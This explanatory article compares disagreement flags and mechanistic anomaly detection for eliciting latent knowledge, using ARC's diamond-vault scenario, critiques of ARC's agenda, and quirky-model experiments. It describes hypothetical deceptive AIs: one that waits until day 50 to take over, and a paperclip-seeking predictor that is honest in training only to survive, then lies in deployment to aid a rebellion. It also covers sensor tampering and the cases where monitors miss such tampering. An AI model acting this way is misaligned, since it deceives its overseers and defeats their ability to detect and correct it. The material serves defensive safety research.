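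Xu applies the same reasoning to a vault with a camera and a scale. Suppose each sensor indicates a diamond half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would indicate a diamond 25% of the time. If both actually do so 50% of the time, the argument is missing something, and adding that a real diamond affects both sensors explains the difference. An explanation of a neural network would consist of a huge number of such steps.

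Christiano's other candidate was causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Researchers start with a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, and how. They replace the activations that shouldn't matter under that hypothesis with activations from other inputs. If the behaviour persists, this supports the hypothesis. An alarm could flag inputs where the behaviour changes under replacements that preserved it on the trusted set. Christiano expected causal scrubbing and heuristic arguments to run into similar difficulties.

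ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the goal as a mathematical kind of explanation rather than one in natural language. A program could find such an explanation and apply it to new inputs even if no person could understand it.

### Scoring a new input

A model may have many reasons for a behaviour, some of them bad. Even if nobody tampered with the sensors in the trusted set, there may have been a small chance of tampering in the kind of situation the set came from, so the best explanation of the behaviour might include tampering. People can't tell from the explanation which reasons are bad. But if they prepared the trusted set carefully, they may be confident that the bad reasons account for very little of the behaviour.

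Christiano's algorithm uses this confidence. In the simplest case, it works like this:

1. Divide the behaviour on D into separate reasons, with shares p₁, p₂, and so on that add up to 1.
2. Choose a number ε that is larger than the total share of the bad reasons.
3. Call a set of reasons plausibly good if its shares add up to at least 1 − ε.
4. For a new input, find the plausibly good set that explains the least of the behaviour. The fraction it explains is the score, and a low score raises a flag.

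If a(S, x) is the fraction of the behaviour on input x that the set S explains, the score is:

score(x) = min a(S, x), over all S whose shares total at least 1 − ε

Taking the minimum protects against misses. The good reasons have a total share of at least 1 − ε, so they form one of the plausibly good sets, and the score can't be higher than the fraction they explain. If the score is 1, good reasons explain the whole behaviour, even though nobody knows which reasons are good. Like the guarantee for the disagreement flag, this one doesn't limit false alarms.

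Suppose ε is 0.002, and consider two trusted sets in which the diamond appears safe for the following reasons:

| Reason | Share if stopped thefts are common | Share if stopped thefts are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | 0.95 | 0.9985 |
| The AI stops a thief | 0.049 | 0.0005 |
| Someone tampers with the sensors | 0.001 | 0.001 |

A plausibly good set needs a total of at least 0.998. When stopped thefts are common, the set that omits only tampering has a total of 0.999, but any set without stopped thefts has at most 0.951, so the only plausibly good sets are the full set and the one without tampering. If a new plan works by tampering, the set without tampering explains none of the result, so the score is 0 and the rule raises a flag. If the AI stops a thief, both sets include that reason, so the score is 1 and the rule raises no flag.

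When stopped thefts are rare, a set that omits them has 0.9995, and a set that also omits tampering still has 0.9985. A new plan that stops a thief now scores 0, just like one that tampers with the sensors.

A smaller ε does not solve this. To flag tampering, ε must be at least 0.001, and then the rule can also omit any other reason with a share of 0.001 or less. When the reasons are separate and each input involves only one of them, the rule flags every input whose reason has a share of at most ε. Its only evidence that a reason is bad is that the reason is rare.

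Ordinary inputs can also cause false alarms if a behaviour has many reasons that each account for a small share of cases. With 500 equally common reasons, each has a share of 0.002, so the rule can omit any one of them and flags every input. Christiano gives a similar example with a billion reasons and an ε of one in a billion. He considers these false alarms manageable, since people could make ε small enough or ask the AI for plans that succeed for a more typical mix of reasons. But ε has to stay above the share of bad reasons, so a smaller ε requires a cleaner trusted set.

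Real explanations won't divide neatly into a sum, so the general version of the algorithm uses sub-explanations, which keep some of the mechanisms in the full explanation and ignore others. There have to be limits on what counts as a sub-explanation. If sub-explanations could accept or reject individual cases at will, as a trained classifier can, then for any new input one could build a sub-explanation that covers the whole trusted set but excludes that input, and the rule would flag everything. The Alignment Research Center therefore wants choosing a sub-explanation to resemble picking terms out of a sum.

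### Whether a bad reason always shows up

The scoring rule can work only if tampering involves a mechanism that some plausibly good explanation leaves out. Ramana Kumar questioned whether this condition holds in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post. A mechanistic explanation describes circuits in a network, and these may not correspond to real diamonds or their persistence. A group of circuits might act like a belief in persistent objects throughout the trusted set without being one. If the same circuits also produced the safe-looking image during a theft, the explanation would still apply and the alarm would not go off.

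Christiano replied that the algorithm considers every sub-explanation that accounts for the trusted behaviour. Some of these can also cover the theft, as long as at least one does not. He tentatively believed that such a sub-explanation would always exist. He asked for a concrete counterexample, including what the thief did and which circuits were involved, but nobody in the discussion gave one.

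Kumar also argued that the approach is unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is gone while the usual explanation still applies, which is impossible if "knowing" just means that the usual explanation no longer applies. Christiano answered that people can test the approach without defining knowledge. They could look for a trained model that pursues a complex plan to tamper with its sensors, and check whether any heuristic argument distinguishes this from its normal behaviour.

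The same question has a mathematical version. If n is prime, then xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n, for every integer x. A program could use this to test for primes, but some non-primes, called Carmichael numbers, also pass, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. A number can therefore pass for two different reasons, and a small change to the test quickly distinguishes them. Christiano found that an efficient method of telling the mechanisms apart existed in every example he knew of with two clearly distinct mechanisms, but he had no general argument that one must always exist. If there are exceptions, a model could behave well for a new reason that no practical alarm could detect.

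Filan imagined a deceptive AI that follows the same plan every day, which is to behave well until day 50 and then take over. In a sense, its reasoning doesn't change on day 50. Xu replied that a proper explanation of the good behaviour would have to include the AI's check for whether day 50 has arrived. If the trusted examples end on day 40, this check gives the same result in all of them. The good behaviour depends on that result, so the explanation fails when the result changes.

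This reply is reasonable, but it depends on how much detail the explanation includes. "The AI does whatever serves its long-term goal" would cover both the good behaviour and the takeover, while adding "and day 50 has not arrived" would limit it to the good behaviour. A useful explanation has to be detailed enough to include the day-50 check, but that much detail can also make it fail after harmless changes. Xu acknowledged that a model might check whether the year is before 2023, which has always been true, and that an alarm could go off simply because the year is now 2024.

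### Harmless novelty

Xu therefore divides the problem in two. In the easier part, conditions stay the same and the AI doesn't need to do anything new. People can flag every mechanism that the trusted set doesn't contain, examine the flagged cases, and add harmless mechanisms to an approved list. Xu suggests that with a million trusted examples, false alarms should occur on the order of once in a million inputs.

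That estimate seems too low if there are many rare mechanisms. Suppose there are a thousand harmless ones, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing on a given input. About 370 would be missing from a trusted set of a million examples, and roughly one in every 2,700 new inputs would involve one of those missing mechanisms. That rate could still be acceptable if someone has time to examine each case.

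The main objection to the proposal, which Christiano raised himself, is that it is harder to apply when conditions change and people want the AI to respond creatively. An honest defence can look like tampering if the trusted set has no robberies, and in the numerical example it did even though stopped thefts were rare rather than absent. In Xu's example, a meteor is heading for Earth, and people would want the AI to do something unprecedented to deflect it, but they would also want an alarm if the AI used the distraction to start a rebellion.

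A reader, Vaniver, argued that such cases are the typical ones. For example, people would like AI to find a cure for cancer, and there is no earlier cure to provide a normal reason for a patient's recovery. Christiano replied that people want the patient to appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that the patient is healthy, but they don't need the patient to stay healthy for the normal reason. Similarly, the diamond should appear on camera because it is there, but any method of keeping it there will do.

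The scoring rule doesn't achieve this sensible goal, because the explanation of the image includes the whole history of why the diamond is still there. Xu considered examining only the consequences of a plan and ignoring how the AI came up with it, so that the AI could think in new ways without raising a flag. But if the devil challenged the AI to a game of chess for the diamond, as Filan suggested, the diamond's survival would depend on the game. Xu agreed that this would probably still count as a different mechanism.

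Christiano thinks MAD could be useful even if nobody solves this. An AI that has to rely on familiar mechanisms could still outperform people, and may find solutions they can't understand. If the main concern is a sudden betrayal, it may also be acceptable to flag every new situation for human supervision. But either option would be a serious handicap in an emergency, when the AI most needs to do something new.

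### Two sensors and a common cause

Christiano's more ambitious answer uses two sensors instead of one. Suppose the vault has a camera pointed at the diamond and a pressure plate underneath it. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or if the AI stops a thief, the diamond is safe, and this affects both sensors. If someone tampers with the camera and the plate, both readings look right, but for separate reasons. The two readings normally share a cause, the diamond's safety, so people could use that shared cause to define what they care about.

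The revised algorithm looks for a sub-explanation that meets two conditions:

- It explains at least 1 − ε of the cases in the trusted set where both sensors look right.
- It explains, for the new input, why the camera looks right and why the plate looks right, taking each of them separately.

The algorithm picks the qualifying sub-explanation that least explains why both sensors look right together on the new input. If even this one explains the combination, the algorithm does not flag the input.

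Xu illustrates this with an example involving five levers and a robber who never appeared in training. Pulling the first three levers builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth lever makes the first sensor look right, and the fifth does the same for the second. Each lever costs a dollar to pull, so tampering costs two dollars and building the wall costs three. An AI that looks for the cheapest plan will tamper.

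Suppose the AI builds the wall. To explain either sensor's reading, a sub-explanation has to include the fact that the wall kept the diamond safe. To explain the trusted set, it also has to include the fact that a safe diamond makes both sensors look right together. Those two facts explain why both sensors look right on the new input, so the input isn't flagged, even though the AI has never built a wall before.

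Now suppose the AI pulls the fourth and fifth levers. A sub-explanation has to include each lever's effect on its own sensor. But simultaneous faults in both sensors were so rare in the trusted set that a sub-explanation can rule them out and still account for, say, 99.9% of the behaviour there. That sub-explanation doesn't explain why both sensors look right in this case, so the algorithm flags the plan.

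A sub-explanation can account for the camera and the plate separately without accounting for both together. This sounds absurd, as Xu admitted, because if the camera looks right and the plate looks right, it follows that both do. It makes sense only if an explanation does not automatically include everything that follows from it. In the simple heuristic arguments that ARC was studying, the average reading of each sensor and the covariance between the sensors are separate terms, so one can keep the averages and drop the covariance. Nobody has shown that explanations of large networks would also allow this.

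Another difficulty arises when tampering with both sensors has a single cause. Filan pointed out that a capable AI's goal of making both sensors look right seems to explain both readings. Xu replied that the explanation would have to describe how the AI manipulated each sensor, but called this area confusing. A replica diamond with the right weight and appearance seems even harder to deal with, because one object affects both sensors. If the predictor first infers that a diamond-like object is on the plate, and only then predicts the sensor readings, both readings trace back to that object whether or not it is the real diamond. An additional sensor that could distinguish the replica from the real diamond would help, but people would have to think of it in advance.

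The AI might also improve the sensors, or the people who read them. Filan asked whether the alarm would go off if an AI kept its human monitors healthy or made electronics more reliable. Xu suggested making such changes slowly. If people add a sixth camera, they can use the first five to confirm that all is well, collect a new trusted set that includes the sixth, and use that set to redefine normal behaviour.

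The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had mostly set the two-sensor idea aside before publishing it, because whether it works depends on how explanations turn out to work. In 2023, Filan asked Xu how much he expected mechanistic anomaly detection to achieve. Xu thought the most likely outcome was that none of it would work, but he expected that if ARC did succeed with the easier problem, it would succeed with harmless novelty too.

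### A former researcher's critique

All of this assumes that someone can find the explanations. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts it. His *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) describes ARC's hope that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the statement of the fact. If this is true and a neural network is just a complicated mathematical object, a program might be able to build an explanation of the network as the network trains.

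Matolcsi's biggest concern is that some behaviours have no explanation inside the model. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text does, and the history behind this isn't in the network. Anyone explaining this behaviour has to accept the pattern as a basic fact, which Matolcsi calls an empirical regularity. But people can't accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to" in the same way, because the reason could be deception. He sees no clear way to decide which regularities to accept.

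Explaining everything isn't feasible either. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A program that looks for the best explanation might use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory before it reaches anything related to deception. The program needs to focus on what matters, and Matolcsi says ARC had no method for this.

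Explanations that involve goals are a further problem because the same goal can explain both honest behaviour and tampering. For example, "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" applies equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras, so an alarm that relied on this explanation would miss a theft. But in a world full of agents, there may be no other concise way to explain events. Most people expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and it's their job to stock the shelves, without knowing the details of how they do it.

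In one reply, ARC compares the search for explanations to ordinary training. Nobody specifies which facts a language model should memorize and which it should derive from something more general; training settles this by reducing the model's errors. A good enough measure of explanation quality might similarly settle what an explanation can treat as basic, allowing only what the model itself treats as basic. A deceptive model would have worked out that it should behave nicely, so an explanation of its behaviour would have to include that reasoning.

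Matolcsi was not convinced, because he doesn't see what would direct a program that looks for explanations to a model's scheming. Training finds whatever improves the model's performance, but this program has to uncover scheming even when the scheming doesn't affect performance, while ignoring countless other details that don't affect it either. Another ARC researcher agreed that false alarms in MAD and empirical regularities were among the most serious objections, and later accepted that no realistic use of the research could avoid dealing with the regularities.

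According to a further reply from 2026, ARC has changed its plan and now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. For instance, if a chess program wins less often after it loses its queen, ARC wants to derive the size of the drop from the program's workings, more accurately than by playing a set of games. Empirical regularities come in only through data from the outside world. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact about that data, which a tiny part of the network can represent. "This model always behaves nicely" wouldn't qualify as such a fact, because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

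ARC also no longer expects to decide in advance which behaviours deserve an explanation. A network with a trillion parameters would get a single explanation of about the same size, which would capture the structure the network had learned. Answering a particular question would then take extra computation. The reply largely agrees with Matolcsi on goals: if an AI builds another AI to do a job, ARC's methods can't guarantee that the new one is aligned.

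The new plan is clearer about where to draw the line, but it requires ARC to explain far more than before. The reply concedes that the agenda now looks much more ambitious, with more of the difficulty in its early steps. It also covers how to find explanations, but not how an alarm could distinguish a harmless novelty from tampering.

### ARC's programme in 2025 and 2026

According to its own research overview, ARC has dropped most of the other approaches in the 2021 vault report and concentrated on explanations. In 2025 it adopted a more concrete goal, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling. The usual way to find out how a network behaves on average is to run it on many random inputs. ARC wants to get the answer by analysing the network's workings, at least as accurately and with the same amount of computation.

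This goal matters for safety because sampling usually misses rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has about a 99.9% chance of finding nothing. An estimate based on the model's mechanism might reveal the risk without anyone finding such an input. The goal also gives ARC a way to measure progress, since anyone can compare the mechanistic estimate with the one from sampling.

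ARC reached this goal in 2026 for one type of network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* studies untrained multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network, with random weights. The method estimates a network's average output without running it, and for wide networks it is more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice. ARC then launched a public contest to improve on these estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

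An untrained network has no learned behaviour, so it has nothing like the normal reason for a diamond to appear on camera. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and describes the next step, handling what training adds, as likely to be much harder. ARC also reported some progress on trained two-layer networks in 2025. It hopes eventually to detect new structure as it appears during a model's training and use this to improve the estimates.

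Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director, says in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that ARC's plan rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he gives less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. He thinks that if the plan fails, ARC may well find out within six to twelve months.

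These goals are mostly about predicting how a model will behave in new conditions. Christiano still believes that explanations could help people specify what they want in terms of what causes their observations, as in the original proposal. But ARC has not spent much time on this recently, because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all. Without an explanation of a trained model, there are no reasons for the scoring rule to compare, so anyone who wants an anomaly flag today has to use something simpler.

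## Which cases each flag catches and misses

A disagreement flag needs a yes-or-no question, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, and at least one candidate truth feature that tracks the model's belief about the answer. It can work on an input unlike anything seen before, because it compares the candidates with one another rather than with past cases. An anomaly flag instead needs a recurring behaviour, such as the predictor forecasting that the diamond will look safe, and a trusted set of cases in which that behaviour almost always occurs for good reasons.

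The disagreement flag therefore responds to a difference in beliefs, usually between what the model believes and what people would believe. The anomaly flag responds when the model produces an output in a way that is unusual for it. A successful theft involves both, so both flags should catch it. The flags differ in cases that involve only one.

Few published works compare the flags directly, so many of the verdicts below are inferences from the definitions. The verdicts also assume ideal flags, meaning that the explanation of the model's behaviour is complete and, unless a case rules it out, some candidate tracks the model's belief. Existing tools fall well short of this. For example, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) found that some anomaly detectors worked well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and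 tasks.

### Camera tampering

Suppose a thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a recording, and the predictor correctly forecasts the footage. The predictor then knows about the tampering in Christiano and colleagues' sense, because its forecast depends on the tampering.

An anomaly flag should catch this theft. The Alignment Research Center points out that a camera playing a recording no longer captures light from the vault, so the usual explanation for its image fails, however good the recording is.

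A disagreement flag should catch it too, because the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there. But their answers can differ by less than one might expect, as in an example from the vault report. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him, and the vault's plan repeatedly accesses one location in the computer's memory. The predictor accounts for the fact that this can corrupt nearby memory and eventually the camera feed. It gives tampering a probability of 49% and a real defence 1%. People notice the memory accesses but don't understand their significance, so they give both outcomes 1%.

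The footage then shows a safe diamond. People infer that either the defence worked or something interfered with the camera. They had thought these equally likely, so they now give each about 50%. The predictor's odds are 49 to 1 in favour of tampering, so it gives tampering about 98%. The gap is 0.48, so a threshold of 0.4 would catch this case but one of 0.5 would miss it. Requiring every candidate to be confident that the diamond is safe would also stop the plan.

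If every candidate is a human simulator, they can all agree that the diamond is safe, in which case the disagreement flag misses the theft. The anomaly flag doesn't use the candidates, so it still catches the theft.

Human simulators can disagree with each other if they imitate different people. One might imitate a casual viewer, and another an expert who knows a hundred weaknesses in the camera software. Disagreement would then flag a theft that only the expert would notice, but miss a theft that none of the imitated people would notice.

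Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest making the reporters as different as possible, for example by varying the network design, the penalties for complexity and computing time, and the people who provide the labels, since different people make different mistakes. At least one reporter still has to notice the problem, which they concede may not be much easier than getting a single reporter right. But developers could try many methods without worrying that one of them had accidentally favoured the human simulator.

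Another idea is to install extra sensors, leave them out of the predictor's training, and show their readings only to the people who write the labels. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* explains how this could fail. A reporter might learn to predict the extra readings too, and then what a person would conclude from all of them. The AI might notice the sensors, or guess their locations from people's past behavior. The reporter would then be a better-informed human simulator, and several such reporters could still agree throughout a theft.

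People could also use the predictor to estimate what an imaginary sensor would have shown. But it has only had to predict real, installed sensors, so its output for one it represents as nonexistent may be meaningless. If the AI searches for sensors and tampers with every one it finds, the correct answer might even be the tampered reading.

### A perfect replica

Suppose the thief replaces the diamond with an atom-for-atom copy. The camera works properly, and any test of the object on the pedestal gives the result the original would have given.

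The anomaly flag should still catch the swap. As the Alignment Research Center (ARC) argued, the usual explanation fails even for a perfect copy. The copy has a different history, so the flag doesn't need to find a flaw in the object. This matters because some fakes could defeat any sensor. ARC imagines tiny machines that take apart the objects in a room and leave imitations. If a person broke an imitation egg, the machines could produce the sound of a cracking shell and make a yolk.

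A simpler test problem has the same structure. One model turns a string of 10,000 bits into a picture, and another detects squares near the centre. The detector usually responds because the bits specify a square, but sometimes four separate lines happen to form one. The Alignment Research Center wants a method that can use the two models' activations to tell these cases apart. Asking whether the picture contains a square would not help, since the answer is yes in both cases.

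The disagreement flag has the same difficulty with the replica. Every good candidate correctly answers yes to "Is there a diamond on the pedestal?", so the flag isn't raised. It is raised if the question is "Is this the diamond that was here yesterday?", because the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

This second question is hard because the predictor may have no concept of an object staying the same. Christiano and colleagues think that even an AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields should agree that an untouched chair is the same one as a minute ago. But if someone had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time, people could disagree about whether it was still the same chair, though not about whether anyone had interfered with it. So a safer question for the disagreement flag is whether the object looks the same because nobody interfered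 with it.

Some owners might not mind a perfect replica of a diamond, but they would mind if someone kidnapped a person and left a double.

### Tampering in the trusted set

The anomaly flag's guarantee requires ε to be larger than the total share of bad reasons in the trusted set. If one kind of tampering has a larger share than ε, every plausibly good explanation includes it. For example, suppose ε is 0.002 and looped recordings account for 0.005 of the cases where the diamond appears safe. The other reasons add up to 0.995, which is below the required 0.998. Every plausibly good explanation therefore includes looped recordings, and a new theft that uses one raises no flag.

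This miss depends more on how much of the trusted set uses the same method of theft than on the total share of thefts, so contamination is most dangerous when it consists of one trick repeated many times. If the same 0.005 is divided equally among five unrelated methods, each has a share of 0.001. The total is still above ε, so the guarantee doesn't hold. But the rule can omit any one method and keep 0.999 of the set, so it would flag a new theft that used only one of the five.

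Contamination harms supervised probes in a different way, because wrong labels favour the human simulator. If 20 of 10,000 labelled examples are thefts that fooled the labellers, the direct translator contradicts 20 labels and the human simulator contradicts none. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, the error rate must be well below one in 10,000. If training takes a billion examples, the rate may have to be near one in a billion.

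They suggest several ways to reduce the damage:

- Developers could penalize an answer only when people are confident that some alternative is better.
- Another AI could point out how a label might be wrong, so that people withhold judgment on doubtful cases.
- Developers could look for the few examples that have an unusually large influence on how the reporter answers confusing questions, then check those labels again or discard them.

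Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about these measures. They think the more fundamental problem is that the two reporters do equally well when the labels are perfect.

A disagreement flag can avoid most of this damage if people find its candidates without labels, as CCS does. They then need labels only to decide which end of each candidate's scale means "true", and 20 errors in 10,000 labels won't change that. But if they also used the labels to drop any candidate that contradicts even one, they would drop the direct translator and keep the human simulators. It is therefore safer to keep a candidate that contradicts a few labels and examine the examples where it does so.

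Finding candidate truth features without labels is already difficult, and a clean trusted set can make it harder. In the last tests described in the discussion of those features, several methods did badly when almost every training example was safe. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes those tests, adds that performance on the command sequences was already low when half the examples were malicious, partly because the methods picked up irrelevant features such as length. The anomaly flag needs a trusted set with almost no tampering, but a search for truth features may work better when many of the examples involve tampering.

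### Two opposite false alarms

Suppose the vault stops a thief by filling the room with a harmless sleeping gas, which it has never done before. The diamond stays on its pedestal, and the camera shows it there.

The anomaly flag is likely to raise a false alarm. Nobody fell asleep in the trusted set, so an explanation can leave out this defence and still plausibly be good. The Alignment Research Center describes this as anomaly detection working too well. Its two-sensor idea might avoid the false alarm if explanations turn out to have the right form.

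The disagreement flag may avoid it without any such addition. The model believes the diamond is safe, and so would a person watching the footage, so the main candidates agree. A novel method doesn't matter if it leaves the answer clear. Christiano and colleagues want ELK to make this distinction, so that people can tell a future in which humans are safe for reasons nobody understands from one in which they are dead but still appear happy on camera.

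But the disagreement flag stays off only if all its candidates handle the new situation well. Candidates that agree on ordinary inputs can give different answers on unusual ones, as the DivDis heads did in unlabelled parts of the plane. The gas might also hide the pedestal from the camera, leaving a person unsure whether the diamond is there, even though the model has the information that it is.

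The opposite false alarm happens when everything works normally but people are wrong. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that knows viruses cause flu, while the people overseeing it blame miasma, or bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party. Asked "Did something pass from guest to guest and make them ill?", someone who believes in miasma might answer no, while the model believes the answer is yes. The candidates conflict, so the flag goes off even though nobody has tampered with anything.

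The anomaly flag should not go off here. The predictor forecasts the guests' illness from the spread of a virus, as it has for many earlier outbreaks, and people having the wrong theory doesn't change its mechanism. If a criminal had instead obtained the guest list and poisoned all ten, the pattern of illness might look the same but would have a new cause, so the flag should go off.

In the gas case, the mechanism is new but people's belief is correct, while in the flu case, the mechanism is familiar but people's belief is wrong. Each flag can raise a false alarm that the other may avoid.

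A narrower question can prevent many of the disagreement flag's false alarms. If the question is only whether anyone tampered with the evidence, the model's answer and the answer from people who believe in bad air can both be no. This won't help when people are mistaken about the tampering itself. For example, they might see glare on the lens and conclude that the camera is broken, while the model correctly represents it as working.

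More capable models are likely to make both problems worse. They will find more solutions with no precedent in the trusted set, which will cause false anomaly flags. False disagreement flags will also increase because these models will encode more facts that people don't believe.

### A predictor that is itself fooled

Both flags rely on what happens inside the model, so both can miss tampering that the model doesn't represent. Suppose a thief exploits a property of the camera that the predictor has never learned about. The predictor forecasts a diamond on the pedestal because it represents the diamond as being there. The camera does show a diamond, but the pedestal is empty.

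The candidate probe that tracks the model's belief and the one that tracks people's beliefs both classify the diamond as safe. Their shared answer correctly reflects what the model believes, but that belief is false. The anomaly flag isn't raised either, because the predictor made its forecast in the usual way. Only the real cause of the image has changed, and that cause doesn't appear in the model's computation.

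Neither flag, however much it is improved, can reveal what the model doesn't know. Someone has to get that information elsewhere, for instance by visiting the vault. Even a visit might not work against a capable AI, which Christiano and colleagues worry could incapacitate the visitor and write the report itself.

An AI can also be partly ignorant. Discussing people who manipulate others, Christiano and colleagues accept that an AI that has never considered an adversary can't defend anyone against one. They think it more likely that the AI understands in general terms that an adversary exists but can't predict the adversary's particular actions. In the vault, such a predictor might give tampering a 30% chance without being able to describe how it would happen. If people gave tampering a 1% chance, the gap of 29 percentage points would raise a disagreement flag only if the threshold were low.

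A predictor might also not represent whether the theft succeeds. If a thief is so skilled that the footage will look the same either way, the predictor can forecast it without determining whether the theft succeeds, so there is no belief for a candidate to track. An anomaly flag might still work if the predictor takes the thief into account, because the forecast would then depend partly on the thief's ability to imitate the diamond, which is not part of the usual explanation.

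Errors in the other direction cause false alarms. If the predictor wrongly concludes that someone will loop the recording, its belief will differ from people's and its forecast will involve an unusual mechanism. Both flags may then go off even though no theft occurs.

### A question with no regularity behind it

Suppose people want to know a single fact, such as whether the night guard copied a key last Tuesday. The predictor may contain the answer because it used that fact to forecast a later break-in.

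A disagreement flag can apply directly to a question nobody has asked before, as long as the candidate probes still track the beliefs they are supposed to track. If the probe for the model's belief gives 0.96 to "the guard copied the key" and the probe for people's beliefs gives 0.05, the gap is 0.91.

An anomaly flag can't determine whether the guard copied the key last Tuesday. No trusted set contains many versions of that day in which the guard did not copy it, so there is no "normal reason" to compare against. The flag might still catch a later theft that depended on the copied key.

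People could try to create a regularity by grouping many questions together. They might define the behaviour as "the model answers a factual question" and use a trusted set of thousands of questions that it answered honestly. The flag could then show that the model's answer about the guard had an unusual source. But some changes of source are harmless. In one of the Alignment Research Center's examples, someone asks a language model whether at least one of two propositions is true. In every trusted case it answers yes because it believes the first, but on a new input it does so because it believes the second. A sensitive anomaly flag would go off even though the new answer was honest and correct.

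The disagreement flag's advantage also depends on the question having a correct answer. In the tests by Canavan and colleagues that mixed mathematics with political opinions, one method, which repeatedly used the model's own answers as examples for the next round, ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. A conflict between two confident candidates could therefore mean that the model knows something people don't, or that the question has no correct answer.

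### Answers that become strategic in deployment

In all these cases the predictor forecasts honestly, and someone or something else creates the misleading appearance. The Alignment Research Center also considers a model that misleads people itself. Developers train it to predict videos, but it acquires the goal of maximizing the number of paperclips. During training, it predicts accurately because it works out that it must do so to survive. In deployment, it deliberately makes false predictions that help a robot rebellion and lead to more paperclips.

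The honest and dishonest predictions use the same parts of the model, including its knowledge of the world. Christiano argues that the model's answers nevertheless vary for a new reason in deployment. During training, the decision to be honest stays fixed, so the answers vary only because the model's beliefs vary. In deployment, they vary because different lies are useful in different situations, and perhaps also because the model is honest in some situations and not in others.

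A simplified formula makes this easier to see. Let h be 1 when the model decides to be honest and 0 when it doesn't:

answer = h × belief + (1 − h) × strategic answer

On the trusted set h is always 1, so the strategic answer has no effect. Suppose the model's average answer there gives a 0.9 probability that the diamond will appear safe. On a new input it believes the probability is 0.1 but answers 0.95. This looks ordinary because it differs from the average by only 0.05. But if the answer had followed the belief, as it did in training, it would have been 0.8 below the average. The strategic part has raised it by 0.85, which an alarm that separates the sources of variation should detect.

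The Alignment Research Center presents this as a hope and has no working detector for it. As with the AI that waits until day 50, the explanation has to be detailed enough to include the decision to be honest. The trusted set also has to be free of strategic answers, because if the model had already told many small lies that nobody noticed, lying would be part of its normal behaviour, with the same result as frequent tampering.

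A disagreement flag could catch the lie more directly. One candidate would give the model's belief, 0.1, while the candidate for people's beliefs would give about 0.95 if people trusted the model's answer. This works only if the model's belief remains readable, and a model that deceives people on purpose may make its internal features harder to interpret. The model might also do harm without making a false statement, for example by adding a hidden weakness to a program. People would then have to ask the right question about the program before any candidates could disagree.

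The flags differ more clearly in another of the Alignment Research Center's examples. An honest predictor concludes that it is probably in a simulation created to influence predictors like it. Its forecasts are reasonable most of the time, but at a key moment it expects the simulation's creators to insert an error, so it predicts something that will not happen in the real world. The Alignment Research Center argues that this is a mechanistic anomaly for the same reason the paperclip model's lies are. But the predictor believes its forecast, so if people also find it plausible, the candidates agree and the disagreement flag misses the problem.

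### The verdicts side by side

In the table, "argued" means that a source gives an argument for the verdict, and "inferred" means that the verdict follows from the definitions of the flags. The arguments about disagreement come from Christiano and colleagues, and the arguments about anomalies come from the Alignment Research Center.

| Case | Disagreement flag | Anomaly flag |
|---|---|---|
| Camera tampering that the predictor knows about | Catches it if the gap exceeds the threshold (argued) | Catches it (argued) |
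| The same tampering, when every candidate is a human simulator | Misses it if all the imitated people would be fooled (argued) | Catches it (inferred) |
| An atom-perfect replica of the diamond | Catches it only if the question concerns the object's history (inferred) | Catches it (argued) |
| A kind of tampering whose share of the trusted set exceeds ε | Catches it if a candidate for the model's belief survives the wrong labels (inferred) | Misses it (argued) |
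| A new, harmless defence | Raises no flag if all the candidates cope with the new situation (inferred) | Raises a false alarm, unless the two-sensor idea works (argued) |
| A true claim that people reject, with no tampering | Raises a false alarm (inferred) | Raises no flag (inferred) |
| A predictor that is itself fooled | Misses it (inferred) | Misses it (inferred) |
| A single factual question with no regularity behind it | Catches a conflict if the question has an answer (inferred) | Does not apply (inferred) |
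| Answers that become strategic in deployment | Catches a lie if the model's belief stays readable (inferred) | Catches it if the explanation includes the decision to be honest (argued) |

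## What experiments have shown

Nobody has built either method in its ideal form, so experiments test simpler substitutes. To study disagreement among truth probes, researchers use probes of uneven quality in place of candidate truth features. For mechanistic anomaly detection, they usually measure how unusual a model's activations are rather than explain its behaviour. They trained most of the models in these tests to give wrong answers under known conditions, so they can check whether a detector flags the right inputs.

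### Quirky language models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created the closest thing to a shared test. They trained language models to answer questions correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name is "Bob".

Each of the 12 sets of questions has its own error. In one set, the question is whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, and the error is to say yes only when the city lies east of Greenwich. The model is right about Tokyo and Lima but wrong about New York and Sydney. In the addition set, the error is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Bob's answers therefore follow a consistent but faulty method, which sometimes gives the right result.

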